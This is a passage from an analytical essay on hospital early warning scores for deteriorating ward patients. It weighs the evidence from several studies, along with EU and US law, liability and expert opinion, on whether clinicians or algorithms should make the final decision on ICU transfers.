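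Gallo and colleagues evaluated the alerts using regression discontinuity. A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is almost the same as one whose score peaks at 65.1, but only the second patient's staff receive an alert. The researchers took the highest score from each hospital stay and fitted one line to the event rates just below 65 and another to those just above it, giving most weight to patients closest to the threshold. If nothing else changes at 65, the gap between the lines at that point is the effect of the alert.

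| Outcome | Estimated change at a score of 65 (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team call, ICU transfer or cardiac arrest | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| ICU transfer | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Team call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

The researchers ran the same analysis on patients from before the alerts began and found no significant gap, which supports the method. They also found no sudden difference in age or other illnesses at the threshold. Still, the main result is fragile, because only 963 of the 9,938 patients admitted to these units during the study had a peak score within seven points of the threshold. When the window was wider than nine points on each side, the confidence interval included zero.

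A bigger problem is that clinicians decide whether to call the rapid response team or transfer a patient to the ICU. A nurse who has just discussed a patient with the physician may see less need to call the team, and that would count as a success in the study whether or not the patient was any better. Deaths don't have this problem, but the estimate for deaths is so imprecise that it allows for a large benefit or a large harm. When the researchers added deaths to the main outcome, the estimated reduction shrank to 7.0 points and was no longer significant.

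### A score that reads nurses' charting

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) uses an algorithm to find patterns in how nurses document their monitoring of a patient. An uneasy nurse may take a patient's blood pressure more often than scheduled, or add a comment to a normal reading, well before the readings get worse. CONCERN's developers say it can identify patients at risk up to 42 hours earlier than other scores.

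*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) reports a pragmatic trial of the deterioration score, run under ordinary hospital conditions. The trial randomised whole hospital units, and the care teams on some of them received the score. NEJM Journal Watch reports that it covered 74 units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% on units with the score and 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients on units with the score also had shorter stays.

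Randomisation makes this much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but I expect a repeat of the trial to find a smaller effect. The raw death rate was 42% lower with the score, a far larger relative difference than Kaiser reported, even though the score only gave people information. The trial also randomised 74 units rather than 60,000 individual patients, so a few units with unusually ill patients could have made the groups uneven.

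The result also bears on what clinicians know that algorithms don't. In Chicago, a two-category label from nurses added nothing to eCART's predictions, perhaps because nurses recorded it only for patients already considered high-risk. Charting produces a signal for every patient, including those no score has flagged. But the signal depends on nurses being free to check a patient whenever they feel uneasy. If they charted on a fixed timetable, or knew that one extra comment could send a patient to intensive care, the patterns might no longer mean the same thing.

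### Eleven hospitals in New Jersey

The study closest to the transfer decision comes from RWJBarnabas Health, where a high score on the Epic index triggers a direct call to critical care staff. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that a committee began testing the index at the flagship hospital in February 2023 and adjusted it because it was oversensitive. The hospital started a pilot that May, three more hospitals followed later in the year, and the alerts went live across the health system in March 2024.

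A score of 60 or more sends a text message to the phones of the rapid response team, with the main reason for the alert. The committee decided against alerting the bedside nurse or the attending physician, to avoid extra work for them and delays for the patient. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, adds that the software withholds the message if the patient is already receiving ICU-level care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or a sepsis alert in the past six hours.

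Researchers from the health system and Rutgers University compared 23,132 high-risk patients from before and after the rollout and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the death rate in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for risk. Team activations rose to 37.5% of stays, but ICU transfers did not rise significantly.

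An 18% reduction in odds is smaller than an 18% reduction in deaths. The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving:

before: 0.231 ÷ 0.769 = 0.300

after: 0.186 ÷ 0.814 = 0.229.

The raw odds ratio is therefore 0.229 ÷ 0.300 = 0.76. The adjusted ratio is 0.82, closer to no effect, which suggests that patients after the rollout were at somewhat lower risk to begin with. Applying the adjusted ratio to the original death rate of 23.1% gives a rate of roughly 19.8%. By this estimate, the programme lowered the death rate by about 3.3 percentage points, preventing about one death in seven.

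That would still be a large benefit if the programme caused it, but other things also change during any before-and-after study. RWJBarnabas was completing its move to Epic's records system at about the same time as it introduced the alerts, so what staff recorded, and how promptly, may have changed at some hospitals.

The definition of "high-risk" could also bias the results, because patients enter the group only if their score reaches the threshold. If staff measured vital signs more often after their training, they would catch more brief peaks above 60 in patients who were never in much danger. If 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients died, and more frequent measurement added another 100 patients of whom five died, the death rate would fall from 23.1% to 21.5% without anyone living longer. Early treatment could have the opposite effect by keeping some patients' scores below 60. The group would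 then lose people with good prospects, and the programme would look less effective than it was.

Patients whose scores peaked just below 60 are a natural comparison group, since the software sent the team no message about them. If their death rate fell as much over the same period, something other than the automatic message was probably responsible. If it stayed level, the case for the message would be much stronger. The comparison would be imperfect, because staff on the same wards had the same training and could see these patients' scores rising. If that helped these patients, the message would look less useful than it was. The patients are also less ill, so a general improvement in the treatment of very sick people might not show up among them.

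The rise in team activations is too small to explain the whole fall in deaths, unless the extra patients were much sicker than average. For every 100 high-risk stays, about 12 more had an activation. If those 12 patients had the average risk of death, fewer than three of them would have died without a visit. Preventing all of those deaths would lower the death rate by 2.8 points, less than the adjusted estimate of 3.3. The teams may also have arrived sooner for patients whom ward staff would have called about anyway. RWJBarnabas Health reports that the benefit probably came from a combination of things, including staff education, greater awareness and the automatic notifications.

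The figures do not prove Pennic's conclusion that earlier bedside evaluation "prevents unnecessary critical care escalation". The number of transfers might also have stayed steady because the teams transferred different patients, moving more of those who would benefit and fewer of those who would not. During the pilot, mortality among patients transferred to the ICU fell by 27%, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Earlier transfers could explain that, but so could transferring patients who were less ill.

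The result is a little surprising because the Epic index ranked patients less accurately than NEWS when Edelson and colleagues compared them at Yale. If the alarms did save lives in New Jersey, getting skilled people to the bedside may matter more than having the most accurate score. Stephen O'Mahony, the New Jersey study's senior author, credits "the partnership around the algorithm".

### Why a prompt response can look lifesaving

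Some evaluations compare alerted patients by how quickly staff responded. Suppose a hospital asks clinicians to confirm each sepsis alert and finds that patients died less often when someone confirmed it promptly. That could happen even if speed made no difference, because clinicians may recognise straightforward cases sooner. For example, if 10% of straightforward cases and 20% of complicated ones die however fast anyone responds, a group with more straightforward cases will have a lower death rate.

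| Alert | Straightforward cases | Complicated cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 400 | 200 | 80 of 600 | 13.3% |
| Confirmed late or never | 100 | 300 | 70 of 400 | 17.5% |

Patients whose alerts are confirmed promptly seem to have a mortality rate about four percentage points lower, but prompt confirmation may not be the cause. Researchers can adjust for how ill the patients were, but only as far as the records show what made a case complicated. A man whose heart failure hides the signs of infection may look no sicker in the records than other patients. If his alert is also confirmed late, the comparison could overstate the benefit of prompt confirmation. It could instead understate the benefit if clinicians respond fastest to patients who are visibly dying.

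Both sides of the argument about authority could misuse such a result. One side could cite it as proof that an alert works only once a clinician has endorsed it, while the other could argue that waiting for confirmation leads to deaths, so the hospital should start treatment automatically. In the example, both would be wrong. The St. Louis researchers avoided this problem by comparing patients according to whether the hospital sent the alert, so staff behaviour did not determine who was in which group.

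### Do better models help only the sickest patients?

*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 2,080,765 hospital encounters in Denmark. The researchers compared how well NEWS and a machine-learning model that also used laboratory results and medical history predicted death within 24 hours. *Complex models, marginal benefits*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same study, reports an AUC of 0.932 for the model and 0.902 for NEWS.

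To judge whether that difference would matter on a ward, the researchers calculated net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the number of correct ones:

net benefit = true alarms per patient − false alarms per patient × p ÷ (1 − p).

Here p is the level of risk at which staff would want to act. If they would act at a 5% risk, each false alarm subtracts one nineteenth of what a true alarm adds. At best, the model's advantage over NEWS was equivalent to correctly identifying 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients. The figure was 0.9 among patients with a NEWS of 4 or less and 78.1 among those with a NEWS of 7 or more.

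The title of Yesil's article overstates what the study showed. The study was retrospective, so no clinician saw the model's predictions and they affected no patient. The contrast between the groups is also less striking than it looks, because few patients with a low NEWS die within a day, which leaves few extra deaths for a model to find.

The Royal College of Physicians' guidance already recommends an emergency assessment for patients with a NEWS of 7, so most of the model's advantage is in patients whom a critical care team should be seeing anyway. The model might help the team decide whom to visit first, but it would take a trial to find out whether that would save lives.

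### Automating the summons and automating the transfer

None of these hospitals let the algorithm decide who went to intensive care. In St. Louis, the alarm went to a nurse who could call a doctor, and at Stanford it led to a conversation. At the 700-bed hospital that Fletcher, Stadler and colleagues (2023) studied, critical care nurses watched the scores remotely and contacted the bedside nurse when a patient's risk rose. RWJBarnabas went furthest by sending the alarm to the people best placed to arrange a transfer, but they still decided whether to do so. The health system's written guideline describes AI tools as an addition to physicians' judgement, not a replacement for it.

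Even at RWJBarnabas, calling the team was only partly automatic. After the rollout, 62.5% of high-risk stays still had no team activation. The suppression rules must account for some of these cases, and in others the team may have read the message and decided a formal response was unnecessary.

A mistaken transfer is also much more serious than a mistaken alert. On the four St. Louis wards that received alerts, clinicians moved 192 of the 1,194 alerted patients to the ICU. An algorithm that ordered a transfer at the same threshold would have moved the other 1,002 too, or about three extra patients a day. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more of the patients who needed to move. Alerts also often repeat. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that its current system has sent 3,966 notifications about 1,437 hospital stays, nearly three per stay. A nurse can recheck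 a patient after each notification, but a hospital can't sensibly move someone in and out of intensive care each time a score crosses a threshold.

Clinicians held final authority over transfers both with and without the alarms, so that authority can't explain the differences in outcome. In New Jersey, the teams saw more patients and transferred few extra ones, and fewer patients died. These figures don't show that the clinicians chose the right patients to transfer, because nobody knows how those they left on the ward would have fared in the ICU. Transferring patients automatically on the score might have saved some of the 18.6% who died, but it might also have harmed some survivors who did not need the ICU.

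Given these studies, the fair comparison for an algorithm with final authority is with clinicians who already receive a good alarm and have a team ready to respond to it. If a hospital compared the algorithm with a ward that had no alarm, any benefit might come from the alarm alone.

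## What the law says about who may decide

Clinicians made the final decision on transfers in every hospital study described so far, and the law would make it hard to change that. None of the main EU or US rules was written specifically for ICU transfers. Laws on artificial intelligence mostly govern how companies build software and how hospitals supervise it. Older laws on data protection and professional licensing are bigger obstacles to letting an algorithm decide alone.

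### When the EU treats a score as high-risk

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. *Annex III* of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including the triage of patients in emergency healthcare. This clearly covers software that sorts arrivals in an emergency department, but it is less certain whether it covers software for patients already on a ward. An algorithm that ranks two collapsing patients for one bed performs triage in the ordinary sense, while an alarm that prompts a nurse to recheck a pulse probably doesn't. Official guidance may settle the point, but the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) were still a draft in May.

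A listed system can be exempt if it only does preparatory work for an assessment, but Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a German regulator's guide, explains that the exceptions never apply to systems that profile people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which includes using personal data to predict someone's health, as an early warning score does. A vendor whose product is on the list therefore can't avoid the duties by arguing that a doctor makes the decision.

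Most ward scores would be high-risk for another reason. Under Article 6(1), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that certain EU safety laws cover and that an outside body must assess before sale. Those laws include the EU's medical device rules, which generally require an outside assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, wherever in the hospital the patient is. The Act does not cover a paper NEWS chart, because it excludes fixed rules that people wrote.

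EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, so none of them applies yet.

| Why the system is high-risk | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Its use is listed in Annex III | Emergency department triage | December 2, 2027 |
| It is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Ward deterioration score | August 2, 2028 |

A triage product that is also a medical device could fall under both rows, so its maker would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

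### What human oversight requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and that they must monitor the system's performance and keep its logs for at least six months.

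Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each decision. Suppose an algorithm orders transfers while an intensivist watches a screen and can cancel any transfer or stop the system. This is full automation as defined here, because no clinician approves the transfers. A hospital could still plausibly argue that the intensivist's power to intervene satisfies Article 14. The argument would be weaker if she were watching 300 patients, because the oversight has to be effective.

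The GDPR is stricter, and it already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision to send a seriously ill patient to intensive care, or to leave them on a ward, surely qualifies. The Article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises. If the decision relies on health data, it is allowed only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and there must be safeguards for the patient.

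The GDPR lets hospitals use health data for treatment, or to protect the life of someone who cannot consent, but neither ground permits a solely automated decision based on those data. A hospital could ask patients for explicit consent on arrival, but some would refuse, and the woman with pneumonia who no longer knows where she is could not consent later. A hospital that wanted to automate transfer decisions for everyone would need a new law.

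Having a clinician sign off may not be enough to avoid Article 22. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token review does not count. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where lenders drew strongly on it. If a hospital's doctors approved 99% of an algorithm's transfers within seconds, a patient could argue that the algorithm's output was likewise an automated decision. But the case concerned lending, and a court might well treat a bedside doctor's approval differently.

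### When the FDA regulates deterioration software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products and leaves the practice of medicine largely to the states. Its rules therefore have more effect on the uses for which a company may sell a ward score than on who decides whether to transfer a patient to the ICU.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

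- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

Under the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, urgency counts against the exemption. Someone who must act at once has little time to check the software's reasoning and is more likely to accept its output. Software that tells a team to come now is therefore more likely to be a device than software that adds a risk estimate to a morning list. Many ward scores fall in between. At Yale, eCART gave a median of 11 hours' warning, which is long enough to examine the patient but perhaps not to make sense of its hundreds of decision trees.

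The exemption covers only software that advises a health professional, so an algorithm that sent transfer orders straight to porters could not qualify. Its maker would probably also need permission for a new kind of use. The FDA has a device category for software that predicts cardiovascular events from vital signs. Under the category's definition, such software must be used alongside other patient information and is not meant to direct treatment independently.

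In practice, hospitals use products the FDA has never reviewed. The Epic Deterioration Index had not been reviewed when Edelson and colleagues tested it. Cognizant describes another Epic product, a sepsis model that missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside test. The model was sold as decision support without FDA clearance, so only the hospitals that used it were checking it.

Clearance does not prove that a product helps patients either. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, which requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 cleared AI devices, of which researchers had evaluated only three for outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission. Radiology products made up 78% of the devices, so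 the study provides little evidence about ward scores. Still, a hospital giving an algorithm final authority could not rely on clearance as evidence that patients would be safe.

### California's new law

State licensing laws are a more direct obstacle to full automation in the United States. In California, only a licensed natural person may practise medicine, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The board considers that AI may not diagnose or treat patients, although physicians may use it as a tool.

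A new law, AB 1979, makes this more explicit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It prohibits hospitals from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Ordering an ICU transfer is almost certainly such a function, though the available summaries of AB 1979 list no specific ones. Hospitals also may not use AI to direct unlicensed staff in these functions, which would rule out using an algorithm to send a porter or nursing assistant to move a patient without a clinician's order.

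The law is less clear about how much a clinician must do. According to an earlier *Legislative Analysis* by the Medical Board of California (2026), the April version would have banned clinical decisions based solely on the software's output and required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output. The July version required hospitals only to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals retained "the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* describes the signed law in nearly the same terms, but *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a duty to ensure that clinicians actually exercise that judgement.

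Under the hospital association's reading, a doctor keeps her ability to judge if she could have cancelled a transfer, even if she never looked at it. The law firm's reading would require the hospital to make some effort to see that she looked. The hospital association opposed the bill in May but was neutral on the final version, which suggests that hospitals expected to be able to work under it. The Medical Board's August list of opponents included Kaiser Permanente and Epic, whose alarms are among the best known in the field.

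Lawmakers passed a second bill, AB 2575, to protect staff who disagree with the software. The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) barred employers from retaliating against a worker based solely on the worker's decision to override the software or rely on it. The March version would also have required hospitals to tell staff in writing that they could override it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), but lawmakers later removed that requirement.

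Newsom vetoed AB 2575. Holland & Knight reports that he considered the "solely" test impractical and thought the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Both objections have some merit. A hospital that disciplines a nurse for ignoring an alert can usually cite another reason too, such as late charting. Deciding whether an override was reasonable requires assessing the patient's care.

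The bill's critics also worried that it might shield employees from all professional accountability, a concern raised in a committee discussion at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Lawmakers then added that workers would still have to meet the standard of care. A nurse who ignored a correct alarm could still have faced discipline for failing to examine the patient.

Several other states have passed laws that sound similar but apply to insurers. Washington's SB 5395 bars health plans from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care when deciding whether to authorise it in advance, and Utah's SB 319 also requires health professionals to use independent judgement in such reviews, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*. These laws limit who may refuse to pay for an ICU stay, but they don't prevent a hospital from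 automating the decision to transfer a patient to the ICU.

### Who can be sued

In most malpractice cases, a patient or family has to prove that the defendant gave careless treatment and that this caused harm. The algorithm and the clinician can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations.

| What the clinician does | Possible harm | Whom the patient or family could sue |
|---|---|---|
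| Follows bad advice | She stays on the ward and dies, or has an unnecessary ICU stay | The clinician, the hospital and the software company |
| Overrides good advice | She misses an ICU bed she needed | The clinician and the hospital |
| Follows good advice | She has a complication despite proper care | The same people, but with little chance of success |
| Overrides bad advice | Usually none | Usually nobody |

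Following an algorithm's bad advice is not in itself a defence for a clinician, who is judged by what a careful colleague would have done. If a patient is grey and gasping, a low score does not excuse failing to transfer him. But if he looked well and the error came from a faulty data feed, the claim against the doctor would be weak, and the claims against the hospital and the software company would be stronger. The hospital may be liable for its employees' mistakes and for choosing or monitoring the software badly. In the United States, it can sometimes avoid liability for a doctor who is an independent contractor.

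The software company may then argue that the doctor should have caught the error, and that her failure to do so was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the company's mistake and the harm. AB 2575 would have barred developers and hospitals in California from using this defence, while still allowing them to present evidence that the clinician shared the fault. The governor vetoed the bill, so they can still try this defence.

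When a clinician overrides good advice, the warning stays on record. At trial, a lawyer can show, for example, that the score reached 85 at 14:10 and that she left the patient on the ward. Her best protection is a note written at the time explaining why she did so. The software company would bear little liability unless it had presented the warning so badly that a reasonable doctor would have missed it.

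A good recommendation can be legally risky to follow if it departs from normal practice. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that a man with severe pneumonia will do better in a high-dependency unit, although most doctors would send him to the ICU. If his doctor follows the advice and he dies, the family's expert will testify that most doctors would have sent him to the ICU. This gives doctors a reason to follow an algorithm's advice only when it matches what they already do, even though they might learn something from advice that doesn't.

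The threat of a lawsuit probably also pushes doctors towards transfer. A family may sue over a warning that a doctor dismissed. If a doctor ignores advice to keep a patient on the ward and gives him the last ICU bed, the person harmed may be another patient who needs the bed that night and never learns why it was taken.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association published a brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The brief is a professional body's position and does not bind the courts.

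If an algorithm decided alone, a harmed patient could sue the hospital for putting it in charge and the software company for a defective product. California law already bars developers and users of AI, here the company and the hospital, from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The company would also lose a defence that drug and device makers often use in the United States, that they properly warned the doctor and relied on her to apply the warnings. Full automation would therefore move much of the legal risk from clinicians to hospitals and software companies, which may help explain why the companies describe their products as advice.

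Patients in the EU can also bring a claim against the software's maker. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and holds its maker liable for harm from a defect, even if the maker was not careless. The patient must still prove the defect and the harm, but a court can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The new rules apply only to products that reached the market after that date, so older versions of ward scores remain under the previous rules.

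### Authority on paper and at the bedside

A clinician can have the legal right to decide and still have little real choice. Suppose software flags a man for sepsis, and the hospital's protocol requires the nurse to give a large amount of fluid within the hour. The nurse sees that he is on dialysis and that so much fluid could harm him. If she needs a doctor's permission to depart from the protocol, and the doctor is busy with a cardiac arrest, the hospital has in effect made the decision, because its protocol turned the software's alert into an order.

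AB 1979 might help this nurse, since she too is a licensed professional and the decision may be within her scope of practice. But if her employer punishes her for refusing to follow an alert, she will not have the specific protection that AB 2575 would have given her. California already protects hospital staff who report unsafe care, though refusing to follow an alert is not the same as making a report.

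Nurses' unions consider this a real danger. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, and National Nurses United campaigned for both bills and argued that staff should be able to override the software without facing retaliation or becoming scapegoats for its errors. In the union's press release, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, warned against relying solely on AI "to do things quicker and cheaper".

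Hospitals reply that the software does not replace anyone's judgement. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (Farouk, 2026), the California Hospital Association told legislators that AI tools "are just that — tools", and listed deterioration alerts among the tools it said save lives when clinicians are at the forefront. Both sides can be right, because an alert may be only advice when the vendor sells it and become compulsory once a hospital writes it into a protocol. A union press release and a lobbying letter are poor evidence of how often nurses feel forced to act against their judgement. A hospital could find out by recording how often nurses ask to depart from a protocol, how long they wait for an answer, and what happens to those who refuse to follow it.

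Doctors can lose real authority through lack of time. If a hospital's software transferred patients automatically unless a doctor cancelled within a minute, a doctor who was inserting a breathing tube would have the power to object but might not have time to use it. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight cites a June 2026 piece in *The Lancet* that describes a human in the loop as often more symbolic reassurance than real protection. Knight, writing for a company that serves insurers, considers the problem worse in claims processing, where reviewers approve recommendations in batches, and argues that bedside decisions are fewer and leave the physician time to examine the evidence. That is probably true of a daytime consultation about one patient, but much less so of a night shift with alarms from several wards.

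Bonta made a related point about her own bill, citing a study in which support from a biased model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. A law can preserve doctors' right to disagree with an algorithm, but they also need time, information and some confidence that their employer will back them.

### Who watches the algorithm after launch

Approving or rejecting one recommendation is different from checking whether the system as a whole still works. A score can become less accurate when the hospital changes its laboratory equipment or starts treating a different mix of patients, and a doctor who sees only her own cases may not notice.

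*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) cites a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", which goes well beyond the finding. A study may not mention a committee that exists, especially if its main subject is how researchers built the model. Doctors at all the hospitals may also have been free to reject every recommendation. Yesil does not name the review, so it is hard to check what counted as formal oversight or whether any of the systems was a ward alarm.

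The finding is still plausible, because US regulators do not fill the gap. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* reported in 2025 that the FDA lacked the capability to assess how AI models performed after it had authorised them. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, was planning a registry in which health systems would report results on common measures. A registry could show that a score performs worse at one hospital than elsewhere, but somebody at that hospital would still have to change the threshold or switch the score off.

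California's SB 503, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require hospitals to monitor the effects of decision-support software and address problems they find or could reasonably foresee, according to Holland & Knight. The law mainly targets bias, such as worse care for patients of a particular race, sex or age, so it may do less about a score that becomes equally inaccurate for everyone. The AI Act's duty to monitor is broader, but it will not apply to most ward scores until August 2028.

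## Whether the algorithm could decide alone

A legislature could change the laws that now reserve transfer decisions for clinicians, and it would have good reason to if patients did better when an algorithm decided without a clinician's approval. No hospital study described so far has tested this, so both sides argue from what happened when algorithms gave advice and from decisions in other parts of medicine.

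### The case for full automation

An algorithm with final authority could order a transfer as soon as a patient's score crossed the threshold. This would remove the waits for an assessment and a senior review, which can last 30 and 60 minutes respectively under the Royal College of Physicians' guidance. Patients could still have to wait for a bed. Nobody knows how many lives this would save, because it is unclear how many deaths result from delay.

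Software can also monitor every patient at once. A doctor covering several wards at night examines one patient at a time, while the index at RWJBarnabas updates every 15 minutes. But the software still depends on what staff record. If nobody has taken a patient's vital signs since the evening, it has little new information about that patient at 3 a.m.

Consistency is another advantage of algorithms. According to *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of language models in emergency departments, people's triage decisions vary, are prone to cognitive bias and get worse when too many patients arrive at once. Kim and colleagues found that ICU admissions depended partly on who had recently entered or left the unit. An algorithm could apply the same rule at any hour, which is an improvement if the rule is good.

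The most serious argument for letting the algorithm decide alone is that clinicians' overrides may do more harm than good. In the London simulation by Festor and colleagues, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. If they did the same on a ward, the net effect of their overrides would depend on how often the algorithm's recommendations were unsafe.

| Unsafe recommendations per 1,000 | Unsafe ones stopped | Safe ones stopped | Safe ones stopped for each unsafe one |
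|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 261 | 3 |
| 50 | 42 | 276 | 7 |
| 10 | 8 | 287 | 35 |

If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, the doctors' veto would be worthwhile only if stopping an unsafe one prevented at least 35 times as much harm as stopping a safe one caused. That is possible, since some unsafe recommendations would kill patients and a doctor's alternative to a safe one may be just as good. But the veto becomes harder to justify as the algorithm improves. The table assumes that doctors would be equally suspicious of every algorithm, but doctors who had used a reliable one for a year would probably stop fewer recommendations, both safe and unsafe.

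### Objections and replies

Clinicians sometimes know things that are missing from the algorithm's data. Doctors treating patients with gastrointestinal bleeding seemed to have such knowledge, though it improved their decisions only slightly. A supporter of automation could accept this and still argue that the algorithm should decide, with staff entering what they observe. A nurse could record that a patient looks grey and clammy, and the algorithm could combine this with the blood results. This would probably capture part of what clinicians know, but staff would soon learn which entries lead to a transfer. If "grey and clammy" always sent the patient to intensive care, a nurse who recorded it would in effect be making the decision.

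Patients' wishes are harder to automate. The hospital could record refusals and program the software to follow them, much as RWJBarnabas already suppresses alerts for patients receiving comfort care. That works when a refusal is already on file, but many patients have never discussed intensive care, and a man might accept a week on a ventilator but not a month. Someone has to explain his prospects and ask him, or ask his family if he is unconscious. If that conversation happens before the transfer and can stop it, the hospital has automated only the proposal to transfer him.

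An algorithm can also fail when the patients or the records change. Suppose a software update leaves the oxygen field blank, and NEWS2 treats a blank as "no oxygen". Every patient on oxygen would then score two points too low. A nurse who saw a patient's oxygen mask could notice the error, but an automated system would order fewer transfers.

Supporters can reply that a hospital could monitor the number of transfers and find such a fault sooner than doctors who see only their own cases, but this would still take time. If a hospital normally makes 21 transfers a week and the fault reduces that to 14, a week with 14 or fewer transfers would also happen by chance about once in 14 weeks. The hospital would probably need at least two weeks of data to be confident that something was wrong, and by then about 14 patients would have missed a transfer.

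Doctors who no longer make transfer decisions may lose the ability to make them, and the hospital will need that ability when the software fails. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes the evidence for this loss as still at an early stage. Relying on advice could cause the same loss, but full automation probably poses the greater risk, because a doctor who only advises or observes gets less practice than one who must choose. Under either arrangement, a hospital could have doctors practise on simulated patients, as pilots practise in flight simulators.

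Finally, if a patient dies after an automated decision, no individual may be able to answer for it. The hospital and the software company could still be liable, and the hospital can investigate the death and explain it to the family. A clinician's signature may also provide less accountability than it seems to. Blaming a clinician who had 30 seconds and no way to check the recommendation would only hide the hospital's responsibility. But the family may reasonably want to speak to someone who considered the patient's particular case, and the hospital cannot offer that if no one did.

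### What data scientists and ICU staff prefer

For *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) asked 19 data scientists how much of ICU clinicians' work AI should do. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The researchers had identified six core tasks by observing ICU staff for 30 morning shifts. They also interviewed 61 ICU clinicians (25 physicians and 36 nurses).

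The data scientists chose among four levels for each task. At level 1, AI offers no real improvement. At level 2, AI helps, but people are always needed. At level 3, AI could do the task alone, but people make it more reliable. At level 4, AI works without human input, and people step in only when something goes wrong.

| Task | Preferred level after three rounds | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 72.7% |
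| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 90.1% |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 90.1% |
| Making diagnoses | 2 | 90.1% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90.1% |

ICU transfer is not on the list, but it most resembles diagnosis and treatment, where the data scientists wanted people always involved. The only task they would fully automate is monitoring, which is close to what St. Luke's software already does when it tracks scores and sends an alert.

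The clinicians largely agreed. They wanted software to take over monitoring if it was reliable enough not to need checking. One nurse complained that checking current systems doubled the work. The clinicians wanted to keep the final say over diagnosis and treatment, and a resident physician said it would be "too dangerous" for a system to start a therapy directly.

Bienefeld and colleagues nevertheless conclude that full automation can sometimes be safer than human oversight. They advise considering level 4 if the AI is at least as reliable as people and clinicians cannot interpret, predict or control it. If the AI is less reliable and clinicians cannot understand it, they recommend either not using it or making someone other than the clinicians accountable.

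One argument for letting the algorithm decide alone is that a supervisor who cannot tell good output from bad will mostly add errors and take the blame. This is persuasive once someone has shown that the AI is reliable, but nobody has shown that any algorithm chooses the right patients for ICU transfer at least as well as clinicians do. A hospital could also make the output easier to understand, or give clinicians more time to check it, before deciding that they should stop supervising.

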